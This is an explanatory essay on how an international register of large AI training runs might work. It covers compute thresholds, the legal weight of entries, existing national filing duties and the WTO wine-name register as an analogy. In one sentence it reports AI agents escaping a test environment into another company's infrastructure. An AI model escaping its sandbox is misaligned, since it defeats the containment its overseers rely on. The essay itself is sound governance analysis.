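# International Registers of Large AI Training Runs and Their Legal Effect

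## What a register would record and what weight an entry can have

An international register of large AI training runs would be a list, kept by a body that several states recognise, of the largest computations that companies and governments use to train AI models. Each entry would record who is carrying out the run, where, since when and on what scale. States would decide separately how much legal weight an entry has. They could agree that all their courts will treat an entry as true until someone disproves it, or that a ministry may ignore the register even when deciding a case about a run listed in it.

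No international register of large AI training runs appears to exist as of early December 2026. The nearest recent text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their model evaluations and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results. A model's results can be filed there without anyone having reported the computation used to train it. In October, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), around 400 scientists asked for an international body with a registry, but of significant security incidents rather than training runs. The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed in September,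 asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. It creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

The great powers' arrangements are further from a register of training runs. The communication channel that the United States and China agreed on in September covers AI incidents, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) finds that it has no enforcement or verification mechanism. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the December milestones of the White House accord with six technology companies concern board committees, internal controls and outside auditors. The closest proposal, in CFG's *Enhancing global AI governance*, is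 a Global Compute Registry that would track who owns computing resources and how they use them. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* placed international proposals of this kind at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage", which still seems right for a register of runs.

None of these texts specifies what an entry would prove in a national court. The account of legal weights below is therefore an analogy based on general evidence law and other kinds of registers.

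### Training runs and their size

An AI model of the kind at issue is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets those values. A computer feeds the model pieces of text (tokens, each a short word or part of a word), compares the model's prediction with what came next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A training run is one continuous or staged computation that produces or substantially changes a model. The definition needs to cover staged computations because developers stop and resume runs, and usually follow the main computation with post-training, which is further training that shapes the model's behaviour.

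The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) measures a training run's size. Each operation is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication or addition. FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Ansari explains that compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers because training at scale needs facilities that use a great deal of power, suppliers can withhold the advanced chips, and the operation count gives lawmakers a number to regulate by. That count is a proxy for what the model can do, which is much harder to measure.

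An invented case, the example run, makes the quantities concrete. A developer trains a model of 5 × 10^11 parameters (500 billion) on 4 × 10^13 tokens (40 trillion) over 90 days. A common estimate puts the computation at 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice that, so four more. Hence:

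6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The estimate leaves out some smaller computations and assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the number to enter is how many they use per token.

Spread evenly over 90 days, the example run performs about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or 1.5 × 10^19 every second. It therefore passes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, after about seven and a half days. Other thresholds give very different dates. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures, and separates the totals above which a run needs a licence or monitoring from those above which it is forbidden. The table compares the example run with the range of thresholds.

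| Training computation | What the figure is | When the example run passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Lowest threshold for licensing or monitoring among the four proposals | After about 11 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Lowest threshold for a ban | After 18 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold; licensing or monitoring in two proposals, a ban in another | After 7.5 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Level to which some researchers would raise the EU threshold | After 75 days |
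| 10^27 FLOP | Highest threshold for a ban | Never |

The proposals disagree on what an entry for this run would be. Two of them forbid a run of this size, so an entry would be evidence of a violation. The other two would allow it with a licence or monitoring, based on its total compute, but one of them also bans processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, which the example run exceeds. A register of lawful runs requires a gap between the reporting threshold and any ban, and the proposals disagree on how wide that gap should be.

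The dates matter because a duty to notify must arise at a specific moment. The developer of the example run chooses the number of parameters and tokens beforehand, so it can calculate the total computation and file before training starts. If the duty arises only when the running total crosses 10^25 FLOP, the authority learns of the run in the second week, with eleven twelfths of the computation still to come. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the authority learns of it on day 75, when five sixths of the computation is done and little remains to influence.

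In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed national registers of models and set an even later deadline, requiring filing before public deployment. That timing suits a regulator concerned with products on the market, but it suits the events of 2026 less well. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) recounts several incidents, all of which happened in testing, before the systems reached customers. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped from a July evaluation into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An earlier entry would not have contained the agents, but an authority could at least have learned from it which computation to ask about.

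All these totals count only the computation used in training. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of how finished models are governed once they are in use, observes that existing thresholds impose no duties at that stage, although extra computation then is one way for a model trained below a threshold to reach frontier capabilities. Developers and regulators can also disagree about which stages of training count toward the total.

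### Notice, entry and permission

Notification means telling an authority that a run is planned, under way or finished. Registration means recording a notified run in a maintained list. Prior approval means that a run may not start until an authority permits it. Suppose the developer of the example run writes to a ministry a month before the start. If the ministry only files the letter, the developer has notified it of the run, but there is no register entry to cite. If the ministry gives the run a number and a date and keeps its details up to date, it has registered the run. The ministry has not given permission in either case, and the developer did not need it.

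A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires each party to report runs above a monitoring threshold to the treaty's technical body before they begin. A separate clause requires explicit approval from inspectors. The draft also contemplates "a presumption of approval" for some runs. This is a rule about permission and, unlike a presumption in evidence law, does not affect what anyone must prove in court.

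Other proposals deliberately stop short of requiring approval. McKernon and colleagues propose a register that would mostly collect information developers already have and would impose no licensing requirements or mandatory standards. In a November 2026 paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues for confidential notification to a regulator, together with risk assessment and mitigation, rather than a licensing regime.

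The distinction between notification and licensing may not hold in practice. A US executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April together amount to licensing. Even if a treaty refers only to "notification", the developer of the example run will plan as though it needed permission if the authority can impose a waiting period or order a pause.

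McKernon and colleagues propose recording the developer's identity, the model's size in parameters, the computation used in training and post-training, the amount, type and provenance of the data, the hardware, the security measures and the results of any evaluations. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. These entries describe models, and a register of runs would need a somewhat different form, because one run can produce several models and one model can come from several runs. For the example run, the core of an entry might be the developer and a legal contact, the location of the machines, the start date and expected end, 5 × 10^11 parameters, 4 × 10^13 tokens, and a declared total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Anyone could then make a crude check by recalculating the total from the parameters and tokens, though this would not catch a developer who understates the tokens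 and the total by the same proportion.

### The possible weights of an entry

At the bottom of the scale, an entry is information only. Anyone with access may read it, and no rule determines how an authority or a court must treat it. Such an entry can still be useful. McKernon and colleagues point to company registers, which make a firm visible and name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so a plaintiff knows whom to sue and where. An entry for the example run could do the same without proving anything about the run's size, and a judge could still weigh the entry like any other document.

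The next possible effect is a duty to consult, which requires an authority to look at the register before it decides but allows it to disagree with what it finds. A ministry considering a permit for the data centre behind the example run would have to read the entry and, in many legal systems, give reasons for departing from it. If the ministry ignored the entry, the losing party would have a ground for challenging the decision.

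Prima facie evidence is enough to establish a fact unless the other side disproves it. This is the lowest weight at which an entry can decide a case. If the entry lists the example run at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and nobody offers contrary evidence, the court uses that figure.

Registration can also be a condition of lawful operation, so that a run or the resulting model is illegal without an entry. McKernon and colleagues propose something close to this for models, by requiring third parties to verify a model's registration before using it. Such a condition does not fit neatly on the same scale as prima facie effect, because it differs in kind as well as in strength. It attaches a consequence to a missing entry, while prima facie effect attaches one to an existing entry. A state could adopt either without the other, and an entry that a developer needs in order to operate might still prove nothing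 about the size of its run.

Conclusive proof is the strongest weight an entry can have, because no one may contradict it. US trademark law uses both prima facie and conclusive weight in one register. Registration is at first prima facie evidence of the owner's exclusive right to use the mark, and it can become conclusive after five years of continuous use and a further filing, subject to a list of defences. The stronger effect is justified there because rivals have had years to object. Competitors of the company behind the example run would have no comparable chance to inspect its computation, and conclusive effect would require every court to accept the developer's own calculation, even if it was dishonest.

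The parts of an entry need not all carry the same weight. The registrar knows first-hand which company filed a notice and when, but it knows the FLOP figure only from the company. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK arrangements all rely on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Some older registration schemes include checks. In the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which McKernon and colleagues describe, inspections confirm what the registered organisations disclose. A drafter could give prima facie effect to the filing date at once and withhold it from the FLOP total until somebody has verified the number.

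### Two burdens of proof

The consequences of giving an entry prima facie effect depend on the distinction between two obligations that are both commonly called "the burden of proof". The burden of producing evidence is the obligation to put forward enough material for the court to consider a point. The burden of persuasion is the obligation to convince the court, which in most civil cases in common-law countries means showing that the fact is more likely than not. A party that bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

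Suppose a statute requires a safety plan from anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a regulator sues the developer of the example run for not having one. The regulator must prove the size of the run, but the developer holds the records. Under a prima facie rule, the regulator can submit a certified copy of the register entry, which gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and this establishes the point if the developer offers no evidence against it. Suppose the developer instead produces logs suggesting that it abandoned the run on day 70, at about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the judge finds the logs and the entry equally believable. If the rule moved only the burden of producing evidence, the logs meet that burden, and the regulator loses because it still has to persuade the judge. If the rule also moved the burden of persuasion, the developer loses on the same evidence.

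A treaty that called a register entry only "prima facie evidence" would leave its legal weight unclear. Lawyers often use the phrase interchangeably with "rebuttable presumption", a rule that a fact is taken as true until someone shows otherwise. Some courts, however, read "prima facie" more weakly, as allowing them to find the fact but not requiring it. Presumptions also vary in strength. In US federal civil cases, the default rule shifts the burden of producing evidence but not the burden of persuasion. Drafters who want an entry to have a stronger effect need to specify that effect in the treaty.

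The courtroom example overstates the difference that prima facie effect makes, because the developer filed the entry itself and a court would probably hold it to its own statement with or without a special rule. The rule matters more when the entry helps the party that filed it. Suppose a second country admits foreign models to its market only if the supplier shows that training stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A self-reported entry of 9 × 10^25 would meet the supplier's burden of proof unless the ministry found contrary evidence, most of which would be in the supplier's data centre abroad. If nobody has checked the figure, the rule protects a supplier that under-reported.

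### Who must report and who must heed

Arguments about whether a register should be "mandatory" often confuse two duties that fall on different people and can exist independently. One is the duty to report a run, and the other is the duty to heed the report, which falls on whoever later has to make a decision, such as a court, a regulator, a customs office or perhaps a customer.

The draft treaty text *Article IV* requires strict reporting but lets almost none of the information leave its international agency. The agency may monitor declared runs, demand copies of the model as training proceeds, and order a pause. It shares information about a declared run only if it finds a violation, in which case it informs the treaty's parties. A judge in a member state could give no weight to an entry without seeing it. For an entry to count as evidence, both sides in a dispute must at least be able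 to read it, since neither can rebut what it has no access to. That requirement is in tension with the confidentiality that developers want and several proposals call for.

The reporting duty also has two layers, because a treaty binds states. The 2025 draft agreement makes each party answerable for reporting its own runs and those of any entity in its jurisdiction. The company behind the example run would therefore have to report it under national law, and its government would have to report it under the treaty. The duty to heed entries works the same way, because a state would have to ensure that its courts and agencies give them the agreed weight.

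Three designs recur in the debate. In a mandatory evidentiary register, developers must report all qualifying runs, and entries are prima facie evidence in every member state. In a participants-only register, states choose whether to join, and entries are prima facie evidence only in those that do. An information-only register is voluntary and gives its entries no set legal effect. States outside it need not consult it, and in its weakest form, neither must its members. If the example run is registered in one country and disputed in another, the second country's court starts from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP under the mandatory design, and also under the participants-only design if its government has joined. Under the information-only design, the court may never consult the register.

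None of the three designs covers undeclared runs, those above the threshold that were never reported, because each design only sets what weight, if any, an entry has. To make a failure to report count against a developer, states would need another rule, such as a penalty for not reporting or a ban on using unregistered models, and they would still have to find the run.

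## Notification and filing duties that already exist

No government appears to keep a public register of training runs, but several require AI developers to file some information. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an evidentiary design because it ties a legal presumption to the amount of training computation. The most direct duty to report planned runs, in the United States, lapsed in January 2025.

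### The European presumption

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. For models "with systemic risk", providers (the companies that develop the models and put them on the market) have extra duties to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 51, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presumes when the model's cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The example run uses twelve times that amount.

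This presumption depends on the amount of computation used, not on a register entry. If the developer of the example run files nothing, the presumption still applies once the European Commission can show how large the run was. A notice makes that easier to show. The act gives the figure in a notice no special weight, though a provider would find it hard to dispute its own figure. An entry in a mandatory evidentiary register would itself prove the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on which the presumption is based.

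The Commission considered a second presumption for smaller models and dropped it. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the Commission's working paper with the final guidelines of July 2025. The working paper would have presumed that a model is general-purpose if its training took 10^22 FLOP and it could generate text or images. The final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23 and called it only "an indicative criterion", which lets the Commission weigh it alongside other factors. The guidelines are non-binding, as the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge notes, so a presumption found only there might not have survived in court. The 10^25 presumption is in the act itself, which applies directly in every member state.

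### When the European notice falls due

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Suppose the developer of the example run settles on its parameter and token counts 30 days before training starts. It can calculate the total computation that day, so its notice is due 16 days before the start. If the two weeks began only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, the notice would be due around day 21, after about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

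The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the duty to notify arises when providers know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Orrick reads the Commission's guidelines as saying that notice may be due before training is complete.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Providers may estimate the computation from the hardware they used or from the model's design, for example by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. According to Orrick, estimates under the guidelines should be accurate to within 30 per cent. For the example run, any figure between 8.4 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP would pass. That whole range is above a threshold of 10^25, but an honest estimate could fall above or below a threshold of 10^26. A treaty that gave such a figure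 prima facie effect would have to specify whether the entry proves the number or only a range.

A European notice also describes a model, and several training runs can go into one model. The guidelines treat everything the original provider does after the main training run starts, including later fine-tuning, as part of the same model. A different company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. That threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the model from the example run. Technology's Legal Edge adds that the computation used for a large model also counts toward any smaller model derived from it, which closes one way around a threshold. It also cautions that the one-third rule may miss some important changes, because its lawyers have seen much lighter fine-tuning substantially alter a model's capabilities.

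The duty can begin before training does, but it depends on what the developer plans to do with the model, which leaves a gap for models that never reach the European market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before a market launch. Orrick notes that a developer who clearly excludes distribution in the EU may not count as a provider at all, in which case the duties pass to whoever brings the model into the EU. The guidelines also give little detail on how the obligations apply during development. A company that trained the example run only for internal use could therefore argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

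### Rebutting the presumption

A provider may attach to its notice "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the provider cannot demonstrate this, the Commission rejects the arguments and the classification stands. Under that wording, the provider bears the burden of persuasion, so the model would keep its classification if the evidence were evenly balanced. The rule is therefore stronger than the US federal default for presumptions.

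The rebuttal has to concern what the model can do. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a provider cannot succeed by showing good safeguards around a dangerous capability. It may also have to show that certain capabilities have not emerged and will not emerge, which is difficult because developers discover a model's abilities by testing it. The Commission keeps wide discretion because the comparison is with "the most advanced models", a standard that rises as models improve.

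Orrick reports that the Commission will consider how far the computation exceeds the threshold when it assesses a challenge, so a provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than the developer of the example run. If the challenge fails, the model counts as one with systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions.

If a provider does not notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, the act allows the Commission to designate the model on its own initiative. It may also designate a model after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must first find out about an unreported model, though, and the same announcement describes a confidential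 channel through which people working with providers can report violations.

### The missing list and the fines

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced how many notifications it has received. It says providers have been legally obliged to notify since 2 August 2025. On its enforcement powers page, it adds only that the AI Office, the department in charge of these rules, has since received information and held compliance talks with providers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who has notified, who was late or whether anyone has tried to rebut the presumption. Even a complete list might not give the models' FLOP totals, and the article does not set how much weight a listing carries in a dispute between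 other parties.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that omits a required filing up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

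These powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and no provider appears to have been fined so far for failing to notify. The AI Office began with formal requests for information, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In both accounts, the requests concerned matters other than the duty to notify. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

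### New York's register of developers

New York requires a filing that identifies companies but not their training runs. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), part of the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, every large frontier developer that builds, releases or runs a frontier model wholly or partly in the state must keep an up-to-date disclosure statement on file. The act's definitions closely follow California's, which set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for models and $500 million in annual revenue for developers.

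The statement gives the developer's names, its principal address and New York offices, its significant owners and three contacts who can answer official questions. The section does not itself require parameters, tokens, FLOP or the dates of any run, although the responsible office can decide the form of the statement and require further information. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. Two companies with the same owners and offices would file nearly identical statements even if one had trained ten models above the threshold and the other had trained one.

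New York's rule is stricter in form than the European one because it makes filing a condition of lawful operation. Without a statement, the development itself is unlawful. A provider in the EU that misses its notice has broken the act, but that alone does not make its model unlawful. The New York section does not, however, give a statement prima facie effect or require a court to presume anything from it. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. A litigant could use that list, like a company register, to find out whom to sue.

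After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. If the developer of the example run had no statement on file for the whole 90 days, the daily penalties would total $90,000. The section leaves other penalties and liabilities in place.

The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the press reported in October 2026 that registration would start in November. The section contains no November date. An early opening for filings would explain the difference, since developers need a statement in place on 1 January to keep working lawfully. The daily penalty under this section could not start before the section takes effect.

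### California's reports

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training such a model. It does not have to file anything at that point, so the state may learn of the example run only after it ends.

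The filings concern risk and deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish its safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

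The summaries sent to the state are exempt from California's public-records law, while anyone can read the published documents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. None of these documents has a special evidentiary effect, though a court could treat a developer's published statement as ordinary evidence against that developer. The quarterly summary is the closest thing to notice of a run in progress, but it would reveal the example run only if the developer assessed internal risks from the unfinished model.

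### The federal duty that lapsed

The closest precedent for a register of training runs is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial capacity for national defence, to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training, who held the model's parameters, how they protected those parameters, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

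A separate duty covered large computing clusters, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second of theoretical capacity. The example run would have been reportable, but its cluster probably would not have been. The run averages 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so if the chips achieved 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the cluster's capacity would be about 3.9 × 10^19. A government that counted only the largest clusters would have missed the run, because a developer can do the same training on a smaller cluster by running it longer.

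In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule that would require companies to report every quarter on any qualifying run under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The developer of the example run could have had to report it months before it started. That would usually be earlier than the EU's deadline, which is two weeks after the developer knows the run will meet the threshold.

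The reports would have created no legal presumption and required no permission. The government wanted them for its own planning, and the Defense Production Act limits the disclosure of confidential information collected under it. The scheme was therefore a compulsory filing with no set legal effect, a combination that none of the three register designs uses. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply with the act's information provisions can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

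President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The bureau had not completed its rule by then and appears not to have issued a final version since. Because Congress had never enacted the duty, the president could end it alone. A treaty obligation to report runs would be harder to discard, provided that the United States had put it into domestic law.

Congress has not filled the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit information to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it deals more with testing models than with recording training runs.

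### China's and South Korea's filings

China requires filings from AI services that reach the public, whatever the size of the training run. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and its 2023 measures on generative AI apply the duty to services capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people. A provider must file details of its algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. Before public launch, generative AI services must also undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted, which totalled 302 services by the end of 2024.

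A generative service that needs the filing cannot lawfully open to the public without it, so the procedure is in effect prior approval, although its Chinese name suggests record-keeping. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore complete the example run for internal use and file nothing, while a small public chatbot trained on a thousandth of the computation might need a full assessment. Under the 2022 rules, a provider that fails to file and refuses to correct the omission risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the authorities can suspend parts of its service.

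South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has a compute threshold, which its implementing decree sets at 10^26 FLOP. The decree also adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how much it could affect people's safety and rights. The operator of a qualifying system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry.

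The ministry therefore receives a report on risk management but no separate notice that a run is about to begin. The report creates no presumption about the system, and the law does not provide for a public register of these reports. Failing to file is not itself immediately punishable by a fine, but the ministry can order the operator to correct the omission and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

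### The channel between Washington and Beijing

None of these duties extends beyond the state or union that created it. The United States and China have agreed on one cross-border arrangement, which deals with incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits.

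The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes an open question about what counts as an "incident" for the channel. One investor asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche describes the case in which a channel would help most: AI agents from one country get into sensitive systems in the other, and the first government needs to show that it did not order an attack. Knowing which company had trained the agents would help, but the agreement does not require either side to record that in advance.

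The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said the two sides would cooperate more on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment covers how finished systems are used and does not require anyone to report on their training.

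Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes global regulation of AI and will not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A mandatory international register would be hard to reconcile with that position. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

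### The duties side by side

The table sets the existing and lapsed duties next to one another. Only the revoked American order required reports on training runs as such.

| Regime | Who files, and when | What they file | Legal effect | Who may see it | Cost of omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model provider, within two weeks of meeting 10^25 FLOP or knowing it will | Proof that the model meets the condition | Computation above the threshold raises a rebuttable presumption, with or without a notice | Commission; it must publish a list of models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; designation without notice |
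| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developer, before operating; renewal every two years | Identity, offices, owners, contacts | Condition of lawful operation; no set evidentiary effect | State office; public list of developers | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid costs |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, at deployment and after incidents; large ones also every three months | Transparency and incident reports; risk summaries from large developers | No set evidentiary effect | Public for some documents, state only for others | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
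| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations; quarterly under the unfinished rule | Ongoing and planned runs, security, test results | Information for the government only | Federal government | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for wilful failure |
| China | Providers of certain public services; before launch for generative AI | Algorithm details and security assessment | Condition of public launch for generative AI | Regulator; public lists of services | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan after refusal to correct; possible suspension |
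| South Korea | Operators of qualifying systems above 10^26 FLOP | Results of risk management | No presumption | Science ministry | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a correction order |
| US–China channel | The two governments, after an incident | Not yet defined | None announced | The two governments | None announced |

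## The wine and spirits register, where the same choice was drafted

None of the duties described so far requires a court in one country to accept an entry filed in another. Governments have argued at length over whether to require this for a register of wine and spirit names. Between 2003 and 2008, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) proposed three competing texts, which differ mainly in what an entry would prove and in which countries. These texts closely resemble the three designs for a register of training runs.

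A geographical indication is a name that identifies a product as coming from a particular place, when some quality, reputation or other characteristic of the product is due to that place. Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Members Meet Monday On Geographical Indications Register* (2011) uses Bordeaux wine as its example.

The WTO's intellectual property agreement, known as TRIPS, already obliges members to protect the geographical names of wines and spirits, with exceptions. One exception lets a country refuse protection to a generic name, meaning one that people there use as the ordinary word for the product. Article 23.4 commits members to negotiate "a multilateral system of notification and registration" for wine names, according to *Multilateral System of Notification and Registration of Geographical Indications* (Mwape 2010), a report by the chair of the talks. The system is meant "to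 facilitate" protection of eligible names "in those Members participating in the system". Ministers added spirits when they launched the Doha Round of trade talks in 2001. The article does not specify the legal effect of an entry or whether a member may stay out.

### The three texts

Hong Kong's April 2003 proposal (TN/IP/W/8), whose wording appears in the WTO's *Side-by-Side Presentation of Proposals* (2005), would create a register that states were free to join. Only those that joined would have to give entries legal effect. Their courts and agencies would treat an entry as prima facie evidence of three facts: who owns the name, that it meets the TRIPS definition, and that its country of origin protects it. Under a footnote clarifying "prima facie", an entry shifts only the burden of producing evidence in legal systems that distinguish the two burdens of proof.

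The registrar in Hong Kong's system would check that the paperwork was complete but not whether the claims were true. To discourage frivolous challenges, a participating state could order challengers to pay costs if they failed to rebut an entry. Its courts would still decide whether a name was generic locally, and an entry would create no presumption on that point.

The Joint Proposal of March 2005, document TN/IP/W/10, proposes an information-only register, though not the weakest kind. Nineteen WTO members had sponsored it by 2010, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. States that join would have to ensure that their procedures include consulting the database when deciding whether to register or protect trademarks and geographical indications for wines and spirits. This duty would fall mainly on trademark offices and similar authorities. The text encourages states outside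 the system to consult the database but does not oblige them to.

Each state that consulted the register would decide under its own law how much weight to give an entry, according to the WTO's *Side-by-Side Presentation of Proposals* (2007), a compilation of members' arguments to that date. An examiner in a participating country would have to look up "Bordeaux" but could then give the entry no weight. The proposal does not require authorities to give reasons for departing from an entry, so a producer who lost would find it hard to show that the examiner had ignored it.

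The third text, document TN/C/W/52 of July 2008, comes closest to a mandatory evidentiary register. Its sponsors included the EU, China, India, Brazil and Switzerland, and WTO Center's *Geographical indications talks produce first single draft* puts the total at over 100 members. Under WTO's *Draft Modalities for TRIPS Related Issues* (2008), authorities in every member state would have to consult the register and take its information into account when deciding on trademarks and geographical indications. Unless someone proved otherwise, they would treat an entry as prima facie evidence that the name met the TRIPS definition in their own country. They would consider a claim that the name was generic only if the claimant had substantiated it.

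This third proposal would bind more states than Hong Kong's, but its entries would prove less, since they would not establish ownership or protection at home. It is only an outline for later drafting and does not specify which burden of proof an entry shifts. Members would have to take entries into account, which is the "mandatory" part, but they would not have to register their own names. A mandatory register of training runs would also need a duty to report.

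The texts also differ in the country where a name has to meet the definition. Hong Kong's delegation explained that its presumption concerned the country that had notified the name. The 2008 text concerns the country where the dispute arises, and whether the name meets the definition there can depend on local circumstances. A training run's computation is the same in every country, so an entry for the example run could establish 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP everywhere without deciding what duties follow under each country's law. An entry that classified the model as dangerous would raise the same difficulty as the 2008 text, because one country's register would supply another country's legal conclusion.

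### The dispute over "multilateral" and "facilitate"

Both sides based their arguments on Article 23.4. The EU argued that "multilateral" in the WTO means binding on every member, unlike "plurilateral" agreements, which members may decline, such as the one on civil aircraft. It read "those Members participating" as the members that choose to notify names, and argued that an entry would have effects for every member. The Joint Proposal's sponsors replied that a reference to participating members makes no sense unless some members can stay out. They considered their system multilateral because every member could help negotiate it, use it and join it.

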